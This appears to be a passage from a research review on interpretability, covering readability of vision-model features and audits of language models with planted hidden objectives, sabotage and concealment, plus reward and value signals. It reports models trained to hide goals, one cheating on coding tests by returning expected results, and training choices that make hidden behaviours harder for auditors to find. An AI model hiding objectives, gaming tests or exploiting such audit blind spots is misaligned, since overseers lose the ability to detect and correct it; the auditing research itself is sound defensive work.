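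Colin and colleagues then designed a new test and applied it to six vision transformers. Two, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from class labels. The other four, all the same size as ViT-B, were *foundation models*, which are models trained broadly so they can be adapted to many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match pictures with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from pictures alone.

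The researchers trained an SAE on the last representation of each model, using about 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. To choose which features to test, they also trained a linear classifier on each frozen model to predict ImageNet labels. They then took 559 pictures from different broad classes and picked the three SAE features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction for each picture. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model.

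For each feature, participants saw a computer-generated picture that activated it strongly, nine real pictures that did so, and heatmaps of where it was active in them. They then did one of two tasks:

- *Localizability*: click on the place in a new picture where the feature should be active. A click on a spot with average activity scores 50, and a click on the most active spot scores 100.
- *Semanticity*: describe the feature in words and say how confident they are, from 1 to 5. A separate vision-language model measures how well the description fits the pictures (*plausibility*), and a language model measures how similar different people's descriptions are (*agreement*).

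About 440 people gave more than 15,000 responses. After checks on attention and practice trials, Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 of them. The table gives the typical scores.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | CLIP | DINOv3 | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Labels | Labels | Text | Pictures only | Text | Pictures only |
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86 | 79.7 | 79.6 | 71.4 | 71 |
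| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.266 | 0.260 | 0.253 | 0.259 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.440 | 0.458 | 0.443 | 0.433 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.51 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.68 |

(Plausibility runs from about 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions of unrelated features score 0.19.)

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it scored lowest on localizability and agreement. An auditor's impression that features make sense is therefore weak evidence that the auditor has understood them.

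The size of ViT-B's advantage is less certain. ViT-S also learned from labels, but it scored 5.7 points below ViT-B on localizability, almost as low as CLIP. The scores also depend on which heatmaps count as correct. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-B fell to 73.8, DINOv3 to 72.4, CLIP to 72.2 and ViT-S to 69.2. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from about six points to less than two.

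SAE instability seems to matter less here. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE on each model from a different seed and found matches for 50 to 84 per cent of the features. Keeping only the matched features changed each model's localizability by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored higher than the other four.

### What predicted readability

More capable models were not significantly easier or harder to read. Localizability had a rank correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy and −0.54 with accuracy at dividing a picture into labelled regions. Colin and colleagues describe readability and performance as largely independent, but with only six models, even the correlation of −0.77 between plausibility and accuracy on the region task was not significant. The results are good evidence that capability does not guarantee readability, but they can't rule out a trade-off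 between the two.

Two other properties did predict the scores. One was *locality*, or how far a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the picture. For a heatmap x with n pixels, Colin and colleagues measured it as

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 if every pixel is equally active and 1 if only one is active. In a picture of 10,000 pixels, a feature that is equally active on 100 of them scores 0.91, and one that is equally active on 2,500 scores 0.51. Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability and 0.99 with plausibility. It might seem obvious that people can point to a compact feature more easily, but people also described such features better.

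The other predictor was agreement with people about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one large set of human judgements, this agreement correlated at about 0.85 with all three measures of readability. On a second set, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant. Agreement with people on finer distinctions, such as how alike two species of butterfly are, did not predict readability, and neither did attending to the same parts of a picture as people do. Locality and broad agreement may also be correlated across these six models, so the study can't show which of them matters.

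In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) compared DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to match human judgements about which pictures look alike. They used the same clicking task and analysed responses from 119 people.

| Model | Localizability | Agreement with human judgements | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 71.2 | 86.8% | 84% |
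| DINOv3 | 78.1 | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on human judgements | 86.8 | 95.5% | 77% |

Comparing the two versions of DINOv2 gives better evidence that training can change readability than comparing six unrelated models, because the two versions share an architecture and their original training. The fine-tuned version's features were more local and, in the researchers' view, visually less rich. Here, the gain in readability came with a seven-point loss of accuracy.

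This result seems to conflict partly with the larger study. The fine-tuning used fine-grained human judgements, but agreement with those judgements did not predict readability across the six models. The fine-tuning may have helped by making features more local rather than by matching human judgement more closely. To tell whether the gain came from the human judgements or from further training of almost any kind, researchers would need a third version of DINOv2 with the same amount of fine-tuning on some other task.

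### Whether class labels make features readable

Colin and colleagues attribute the gap in readability across the six models to the way foundation models are trained in general, since it appeared whether or not the training used text. They suggest that such models may develop features that work well but that people can't easily recognise. This is a more cautious reading of the results than concluding that training on labels gives readable features.

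The selection of features could also have produced part of the gap. The study included only features that mattered to a classifier of ImageNet labels. In a network trained on similar labels, the last layers are organised around the classes, so the features that matter most to the classifier are likely to respond to objects that have names. A network trained without labels may spread the same information over many features, and the three that contribute most could be diffuse or hard to describe. Its other features, which the classifier does not need, might be just as readable as those of ViT-B, but nobody tested them.

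Choosing features this way is reasonable because it compares features that do the same job in each model. Colin and colleagues do not discuss whether it favours networks trained on labels. They also do not state which pictures and labels the two supervised models learned from, so readers can't tell how closely that training matched the classifier. They do list training data among the factors they did not examine that might affect readability.

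The study is also limited to the last representation of each model, where Kornblith and colleagues and Grigg and colleagues found that objectives matter most. The models might be equally readable in their middle layers.

The fine-tuned DINOv2 reached 86.8 after training on pictures alone and then on judgements of similarity, which is some evidence against a special role for class labels. DINOv3 adds to that evidence, since it was trained without any labels and scored about nine points higher than DINOv2 in the larger study. Its objective explicitly encourages local features, but it also trained on a larger scale with better-filtered data, so the objective may not explain the whole improvement.

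### When data, size and objective vary together

Most existing models differ in several ways at once, and comparing more of them does not help if those differences always occur together. If every model trained on captions used billions of pictures and every supervised model used millions, even a thousand models would not show whether the captions or the number of pictures made the features different. Statistical adjustment would not help either, because there would be no captioned models with small data sets to compare. Matching the models on size, as Colin and colleagues did for five of their six, removes only one of the possible causes.

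Two networks trained on the same objective may still differ. Shi and colleagues studied a simple linear autoencoder, in which one matrix encodes the input and another decodes it. Stretching the representation and shrinking the decoder to match leaves every output the same, so the objective does not determine how far the representation is stretched in each direction. Under plain gradient descent, the amount of stretching depended on the random starting weights. At each finite sample size, none of 48 pairs of runs reached a CKA similarity of 0.99, and more data did not help. When the researchers added a penalty on large weights, the runs agreed reliably once they had enough data. A difference between two networks therefore means little unless it is compared with the difference between two runs of the same network, which Kornblith and colleagues measured for each of their losses.

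A low similarity score means that two networks arrange the inputs differently, so it also does not establish objective leakage. The objective may have led one network to drop information, stretch some directions, or add information about the reward. These possibilities would matter to an auditor in different ways, and the auditor could distinguish them only with probes or interventions on particular features.

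To test directly how the training objective affects the readability of features, researchers would train one architecture on the same captioned and labelled pictures with the labels, with the captions, or with the pictures alone, using several random seeds for each objective. They would then choose features from the middle layers as well as the last by a rule independent of the objectives, such as a random draw from those that are active often enough, and show them to people.

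## Audits of language models given a known hidden objective

Comparing networks can show that an objective changed the features, but not whether an auditor could work out the objective from them. Nobody knows for certain whether an ordinary language model has a hidden goal, so there is no way to check the auditor's answer. If the auditor finds no hidden goal, the model may have none, or the auditor may have missed it. Researchers therefore train a known goal or behaviour into a model, give the model to an auditor who does not know what they planted, and score the auditor's answer. They call such models *model organisms*, after the species that biologists use in experiments.

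Planting a hidden objective in a model shows whether an auditor misses it. A fair test also needs models with nothing planted, because an auditor who reported a hidden objective in every model would never miss one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The test was easy because the three models were not trained to hide their sabotage. Five models are also too few to estimate an error rate.

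### A blind test with human teams

Developers often train language models on scores from a second network, the *reward model*, whose scores are sometimes wrong. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from the reward model and to conceal this objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four teams who did not know the objective found it.

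The auditors' methods included questioning the model, analysing data and inspecting SAE features. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, credit the teams' success to the features. But when a team combines methods, its success doesn't show how much each one contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat the audit with and without SAEs, which the same people cannot do once they know the answer.

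Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, built an agent that can chat with a model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in the challenge that the human teams had faced. In one example, the agent used interpretability to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with further checks. Most later studies use agents of this kind, which makes it possible to compare tools over hundreds of audits.

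### Subtracting the original model

Researchers usually plant an objective by fine-tuning an existing model on a small, specialised data set. An auditor who has both versions of the model can compare their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this in five steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each passage.
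2. Subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all the passages. This gives one vector, δ̄, for each of the five positions.
3. Read δ̄ as words. The *logit lens* applies the model's output layer to it, as if it were a final activation, and lists the most probable tokens. *Patchscope* inserts it into a prompt that leads the model to name whatever the vector represents.
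4. Amplify δ̄ by adding a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers 20 everyday requests. The multiple is the largest that still gives coherent text.
5. Give the words and the answers to an agent, which may also send a few prompts to both models. The agent describes the fine-tuning, and another language model grades the description from 1 to 5.

Averaging removes most of what depends on a particular passage and leaves a constant shift that fine-tuning added regardless of the input. For example, one model had learned to prefer cats from fine-tuning on lists of numbers. Its difference vector gave the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and amplifying the vector made the model answer a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about a "cozy cat coffee". The word "cat" can't have come from the fine-tuning data, so here the vector reflected something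 the model had learned and not just the vocabulary of its training text.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six were trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat model. The table compares agents given the activation differences with the best agent that could only chat.

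| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to reach. For a model with false facts about baking, it requires only naming the subject. For a model trained on bad financial advice, it requires identifying either the subject or the fact that the advice is bad. The 91 per cent therefore mostly reflects success at finding the subject of the fine-tuning data. That gives an auditor a good lead, but an audit of a model trained to give sound financial advice might turn up much the same words.

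The researchers suspect that the shift is a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by making baking words more likely everywhere, and no training example penalises this. They tested the idea by replacing the part of each fine-tuned activation that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. In the third, the effect on ordinary text was slight and no larger than the effect of replacing unrelated directions.

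If overfitting is the cause, adding unrelated documents should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and mixed in up to 80,000 passages of web text. Even 4,000 passages greatly reduced the trace, and with equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade was above 2. But mixing also weakened the planted beliefs, most clearly in the Llama model, whose trace fell to the baseline with 4,000 passages. Some of the loss in readability may therefore have come from a weaker planted objective.

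### What other models cannot explain

Subtraction requires an earlier version of the model. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare the model with a panel of four others instead. They run the panel on the same text and train a large SAE whose encoder E reads the activations h₁ to h₄ of all four models together. Its output z is a single list of 65,536 features. Each panel model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from the shared list:

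z = E(h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) and ĥᵢ = Dᵢz.

To audit a new model, they leave the encoder unchanged and fit only a new decoder, D, on ordinary text. They then train a second, smaller SAE on the residual, r = h − Dz, which is the part of the model's activity that the shared features fail to reconstruct.

The residual contains much more than hidden objectives. Before any objective was planted, the shared features left 59 per cent of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained and 73 per cent of Qwen's. To find a planted objective, Wu and Che use *audit prompts*, which bring it out, and *control prompts*, which are matched, harmless questions that do not. They rank residual features by how much more active they are on the audit transcripts than on the control transcripts. Without the controls, features for ordinary parts of a chat could rank just as high.

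In one study, researchers planted the same three objectives in Mistral and Qwen: promoting a fictional dessert brand, arguing for Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six reported runs, a feature for the planted objective ranked first. On Mistral, the best feature from an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) ranked 12th on average, and the best from a dictionary shared with one other model ranked 9th.

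The comparison does not isolate the benefit of subtracting the shared features, because the dictionaries were also trained on different data. Wu and Che trained the residual SAE on the audit and control transcripts, and in one case more than half of its training tokens came from transcripts in which the model promoted the dessert. They trained the two rival dictionaries on 400 million tokens, and a few hundred transcripts could make up only a tiny part of that. An ordinary SAE trained on the same transcripts might also have ranked the dessert first. Similarly, an SAE trained on selected reasoning texts separated high-reward from low-reward solutions when a general one did not.

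Wu and Che then tested whether the features influenced the output. They combined the six top-ranked residual features into one direction and pushed activations against it as the model wrote each token. The share of audit answers containing the planted objective fell from 100% without the push to 58.8% at strength 14, 5.0% at 15 and 0% at 16, averaged over the three objectives and two models. Pushing only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at strength 64.

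The objective appeared in none of the control answers at any strength of the intervention, so the intervention did not spread it to unrelated questions. But the rate was already zero before the intervention, so it could not have revealed damage to the model's ordinary answers. Wu and Che warn that such interventions can make answers generic, and describe theirs as a diagnostic tool. A stricter control would also check whether the answers still made sense.

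The audit also began with prompts chosen to bring out the objective. Every answer promoted the dessert brand, so anyone who read them would have noticed it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method can locate and suppress a known behaviour than that it can discover an unknown one. The method would also miss an objective that the whole panel shared, because the shared features would account for it. If similar reward training had changed all five models in similar ways, the residual would contain little sign of it.

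### Internal tools compared with questioning

Auditors have little need to read a model's features if they can learn its goal by asking it. To compare the two approaches, Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up often, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

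The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 documents that described it. Many of these models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to reveal it. They trained half only on answers that kept the behaviour hidden, and trained the other half on such answers while also penalising answers that revealed it.

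The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, 35.5 per cent of audits succeeded. The best tools prompted the target in unusual ways, using an auxiliary model to generate many prompts. One had the target continue a plain text that was not formatted as a conversation, which raised success to 58.0 per cent. Others had the target write the user's next message (53.2 per cent) or continue an answer that someone else had begun (51.6 per cent).

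The five tools that used activations were SAEs, the logit lens, two forms of steering, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against revealing it | Average change with an internal tool, compared with chat alone |
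|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Good examples only | less than 1 point |
| Documents | Good examples and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Good examples and penalties | −3.8 points |

A tool can lower the success rate by producing false leads. Steering towards honesty, for instance, often made a model claim faults it did not have. The investigator then pursued these false leads, and the overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

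In other cases the tool gave useful information, but the investigator did not use it well. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. SAE features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. On a model with a bias against AI regulation, SAE features raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15. The benchmark therefore measures both how informative the features are and how well one investigator uses them, and a more capable investigator might get more from the same SAE.

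In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled what auditors could learn by asking a model about its decisions. They fine-tuned 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed properties. A hidden rule based on one to four of those properties determined the correct decision. A third of the models were trained to explain their decisions with the true rule, a third to give a false rule, and a third were not trained to explain their decisions. The auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the others.

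When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, the best internal method, *gradient attribution*, improved accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points. It estimates how much a small change in each property would alter the decision. SAEs, the logit lens and a method that traces the path of a computation did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that these methods' readings depended mostly on which properties and values were in the question, whether or not the decision used them. Probes have a similar problem, since they can recover information a network does not use.

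They also proved a limit on what an internal tool can add. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V any explanation, W the tool's output, X a new question and Y the model's answer. Then

best accuracy with W − best accuracy without W ≤ √(½ I(Y;W | D,V,X)),

where the information is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If W adds 0.02 nats about the answer, it can improve accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If a true explanation already determines the answer, W adds nothing. A successful audit with an internal tool therefore says little about the tool unless another auditor who could only ask questions did worse.

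Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, made this comparison with a more realistic failure. They trained medical models to use a patient's sex, age or race as a shortcut, for example by choosing a lower drug dose for Asian patients. Across 163 models, SAE features, steering and a method related to the logit lens all helped an auditing agent find the racial bias. For the age bias, steering lowered the average grade by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. Questioning alone worked best on models that mentioned the patient's group in their written reasoning.

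### Whether planted objectives are unusually easy to find

The main objection to this evidence is that planting an objective may leave a stronger and more specific trace than ordinary training. Minder and colleagues raise this objection to their own results. When they applied their method to models with broad chat training, they found little or no trace. For five of the planted false facts, they also compared the final model with the model before chat training, so that the difference included the effects of both chat training and planting. The agent identified the planted facts about as well as before, which suggests that the short, specialised training accounted for most of the difference. A method that works on models trained this way might find nothing after training on varied data with many objectives.

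Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection by planting the same three behaviours in more and less realistic ways. The behaviours were belief in false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used two models of about a billion parameters each. One was OLMo 2, whose developers published its full training data, so the researchers could repeat a late stage of its training with some examples altered. For the food preference, they rewrote existing answers in the data, so the model learned the preference alongside everything else it learns at that stage. They call this *integrated* training.

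A behaviour that appears more often is easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until all versions showed it about equally often. Integrated training still gave nearly the lowest scores with activation oracles and steering for every behaviour in both models. The logit lens did not follow this pattern for the food preference. Retraining the baking models with the data in a different order changed the scores much less than changing the training method did, so random variation is unlikely to explain the differences between methods.

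Training a new model on a planted model's answers made the behaviour even harder to find. Activation oracles identified it in 16.3 per cent of trials with these *distilled* models, against 41.1 per cent with directly trained ones. The rate was 5.6 per cent for distilled models when the first model had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models may be easy to read because their training data has an unnatural style, which distilled models do not pick up because they learn from the first model's normal answers.

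These results support the objection, but they also cast doubt on mixing in other data as a remedy. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made activation oracles clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons on OLMo models, more accurate in two, and about equally accurate in four. Minder and colleagues had found a large drop with much less added data. The results may differ because mixing weakened the planted beliefs in Minder and colleagues' experiment, while Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep each behaviour equally strong. The two groups also used different tools and planting methods, so this explanation needs a direct test.

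Wang and colleagues showed that specialised fine-tuning does not always leave a trace that reveals its subject. They applied Minder and colleagues' subtraction to their medical models and found almost no words related to the planted bias, even though they had not mixed any other data into the training. They had trained these models only to choose an answer, using cases with the patient characteristic and similar cases without it. The right choice in such data depends on the patient, so a constant shift would not help much, which may be why they found so little. When they tested the baking models, they found that document training did leave readable traces, and in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, document-trained models were the easiest to audit. The evidence for an unusually strong trace is therefore best for objectives planted with documents on a single subject.

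Planting a rule can also make a model harder to read by damaging its other abilities. Wang and colleagues found that a sample of the models released with *Pando* kept 86 per cent of the original model's score for chat quality but scored only 47 per cent of the maximum for natural-looking reasoning. When they planted the same rules more gently, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the logit lens's poor results. In the medical models, however, preserving abilities had mixed effects. Models with better medical accuracy gave clearer internal signs of the racial bias, while models with better chat quality gave weaker signs of the bias about sex.

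For more natural models, Wang and colleagues recommend moving the planted model's weights part of the way back to the original's:

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_planted.

In one model with the age bias, moving a fifth of the way back (q = 0.8) left the bias about as frequent as before, and the model's other abilities recovered as q fell further. The paper advises against mixing in chat data, which Minder and colleagues had recommended, because this made the model's written reasoning less like the original's in all six comparisons.

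A single model with a planted objective therefore cannot show how well a tool would work on others. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models that were trained in different ways but show the behaviour equally strongly. Their own tools generally did better when they could compare the model with a reference model, which auditors of the most advanced models often lack. They expect objectives planted earlier in training to be even harder to detect, because the signal would mix more thoroughly with everything else the model learns. Their integrated training altered only one late stage, and a preference for Italian food is much simpler than a goal that a model pursues across many tasks.

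## Reward and value signals in language models trained in the ordinary way

The developers of an ordinary language model know at least one of its objectives for certain: the reward they used to train it. Nobody planted this objective for an audit, so its traces may be fainter than those of planted objectives. Several studies report finding signals related to reward, but it is harder to tell whether training on the reward produced them or whether the model would have had them anyway.

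### How reward enters training

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then tune it, often on human preferences or on answers that a program can check.

In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. If the preferred answer scores r₁ and the other r₂, the loss is −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the sigmoid function. Scores of 2 and 1 give a loss of 0.31, and swapping them gives 1.31. The language model then learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

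When an answer can be checked, a rule assigns the reward, such as 1 if the final answer to a maths problem is correct and 0 if not. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and its value is the probability that the model will reach a correct answer from there. The *temporal-difference error* (TD error) is the change in estimated value from one step to the next or, at the end, the actual reward minus the last estimate. If a step raises the estimated chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, the TD error is 0.3.

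Reinforcement learning doesn't always involve training a network to estimate value. PPO, the algorithm in Garcin and colleagues' experiments, needs a second model to do this. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) explains that a newer algorithm, GRPO, relies less on such estimates because it samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, and two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Before any rescaling, training strengthens the correct answers in proportion to 0.75 and weakens the wrong ones in proportion to 0.25.

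### Learned feedback patterns

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to read the training feedback from a tuned model's activations. (Luke Marks, the first author, is not the Marks who led the hidden-objectives audit.) They used PPO to train three models with 70 to 160 million parameters to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward was roughly the sum of the words' sentiment ratings in VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. They also used DPO to tune these models and the larger Gemma-2b, once to prefer helpful and harmless answers and once to prefer toxic ones.

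For the film reviews, their method had four steps:

1. Find the five layers whose weights changed most during tuning, and train SAEs on their activations.
2. Write sentences in sets of three, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful".
3. Measure how far the SAEs' output for the positive and negative words lies from their output for the neutral word. Count the distance as positive for "great" and negative for "awful".
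4. Train a linear probe to predict this signed distance from the SAEs' output, scale it to the range of the reward, and compare the predictions with the VADER ratings.

The probes' predictions barely correlated with VADER's ratings. The rank correlation was 0.093 for the best model, and the other two, at 0.042 and 0.023, were not significantly different from zero. For one model, the probe gave "precious" −0.81, while VADER rates it 2.7. The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones, giving the right sign to 76 to 82 per cent of the positive words and 84 to 92 per cent of the negative ones. The predictions were more accurate for words that the tuned model wrote more often, which leads Marks and colleagues to suggest that the models may not have learned the finer ratings.

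For the models tuned with DPO, the probes only had to classify the feedback as positive or negative, and they did so with at least 99.8 per cent accuracy. But the positive and negative texts differed in how harmful or toxic they were, a difference that a language model probably represents even without tuning. The probes were also equally accurate whether tuning had rewarded or penalised toxicity. A probe that detected only toxicity would be too, since swapping the labels makes the task no harder. For the film-review task, the same probe on each model before tuning would have been a better baseline than the untrained regression that was used.

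To validate the probes, Marks and colleagues had GPT-4 describe SAE features and pick out those related to the film-review task. These features were active in 14 to 20 per cent of the inputs for which the probe predicted strongly positive feedback, compared with 4 to 9 per cent for the average feature. Setting the task-related features to zero lowered the average reward from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, but had no effect in a third. This is some evidence that the models used the features to write positive reviews, though a model that had never received feedback might use the same features when asked for a positive review.

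Later work studies larger models and rewards for correct answers, so it looks for signals of the model's own chance of success.

### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, claim that a small set of "neurons", meaning single coordinates of a layer's representation, holds this information. The mathematical link between policy and value partly motivated their work.

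Their value probe is a small network with 1,024 hidden units. It reads one layer's representation after each token and outputs an estimated value V. Let s₀ be the state before the answer begins, s_T the state at its end, and r the reward. The probe trains to minimise the average over many answers of

Σ δₜ², where δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) during the answer and r − V(s_T) at the end.

The discount γ is 0.99999, close enough to 1 to make almost no difference. If the probe's estimates for a short answer are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 and the answer is correct, the errors are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and the loss is 0.11. Training pulls the last estimate towards the actual result and each earlier estimate towards the one after it.

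Xu and colleagues then ranked the coordinates by the total size of the probe's weights on them, removed the lowest-ranked from the probe, and tested whether V(s₀) could still separate the questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. The AUC hardly fell, even with 99 per cent of the coordinates removed. They call the remaining coordinates *value neurons*. The pattern held for Qwen, Llama and Phi models, and for coding and instruction-following as well as maths.

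The test shows that a few coordinates are enough for the probe, but not that the information is concentrated in them, because the discarded coordinates might predict success just as well. Running the probe on the discarded coordinates alone would show whether they do.

The researchers also looked for *dopamine neurons*, named after the brain cells that signal unexpected reward. They divided each answer into paragraphs, had the model complete the answer several times from the end of each paragraph, and used the share of correct completions as the value at that point. They then trained a second probe to predict the change in value from one paragraph to the next, using only paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3. In their examples, one coordinate in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. The rank correlation between the probe's predictions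 and the estimated changes averaged 0.28 across all the layers of one model.

Probes on the best layers helped three models solve more of the competition maths problems in MATH500. Each model wrote four versions of each paragraph. The models solved an average of 72.3 per cent of the problems when they kept the version the probe scored highest, and 66.1 per cent when they kept one at random.

### Switching the units off

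Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on its value neurons. They took a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, set the top 1 per cent of value neurons in one layer to zero, and measured accuracy on MATH500. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of random units, units chosen by a probe for the next token, and units chosen by Wanda, a method for choosing which parts of a network to remove. The intact model solved 75.2 per cent of the problems.

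| Layer | Value neurons | Random units | Next-token probe | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

The model clearly depends on these units, but perhaps not because they encode value. The researchers support the value explanation mainly by a comparison with factual recall. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 cut accuracy from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent on grade-school maths and from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent on science questions. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on one and fell from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on the other.

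However, zeroing the units in layer 2 did the least damage to maths. Zeroing them in layer 5 left the model with almost no maths ability, and might have made factual recall collapse too. The tasks also differ in length. A maths solution can run to hundreds of tokens, and an error in any of them can spoil the answer, while naming a person or place takes only a few. General damage to the model could therefore look like damage to reasoning.

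Xu and colleagues describe these interventions as preliminary and name two possible confounds. First, a probe trained on a different sample of the model's answers might select different units. They list only one random seed in their settings, and Paulo and Belrose's results with SAEs show that the seed can matter a lot. Second, the value neurons may overlap with the coordinates that carry massive activations, and zeroing those coordinates could disrupt the model regardless of what they encode.

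They partly checked for the second problem. In layer 2, zeroing four other kinds of known outlier lowered accuracy on MATH500 by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. A stricter control would pair each value neuron in all four layers with another unit of similar activation size. The researchers also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't report what she found. They conclude that the interventions "confirm" a specific tie to reward, which is too strong given their own caveats.

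### Competence or leaked reward

Even if the value neurons do encode value, something other than the training reward may be the cause. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, value is the model's chance of being right. A model that has never received a reward also has some chance of being right, and researchers can train a value probe on that model by grading its answers. Learning to predict text could also lead a model to encode some information about how hard a problem is, since hard problems tend to come with longer solutions and more mistakes.

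Some of the signal probably reflects how difficult the question looks. Xu and colleagues compared value neurons with simpler ways to predict whether an answer will be correct before it begins. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the AUC was 0.67 for value neurons and 0.62 for question length. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, length was the better predictor on both sets. The value neuron results also used the best pruning ratio in each case, which favors them. They came from layers 2 to 4, where the network has barely begun to work on the problem. At the end of the answer the AUC was mostly above 0.8, but by then the probe can use signs of how the solution went.

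The most direct evidence comes from comparing models with and without reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct can't serve as controls because both were tuned further after pretraining. But Xu and colleagues also trained value probes on the base model Qwen-2.5-7B and on two models that other developers had trained from it with reinforcement learning. They measured the overlap between sets of value neurons by dividing the number of shared neurons by the number that appeared in at least one set.

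| Models compared | Overlap of the top 1% | Share of each set in common |
|---|---|---|
| Base and SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.283 | 44% |
| Base and PPO-Zero | 0.290 | 45% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero | 0.236 | 38% |
| Random sets | 0.005 | 1% |

(The last column follows from the overlap and the equal size of the sets.)

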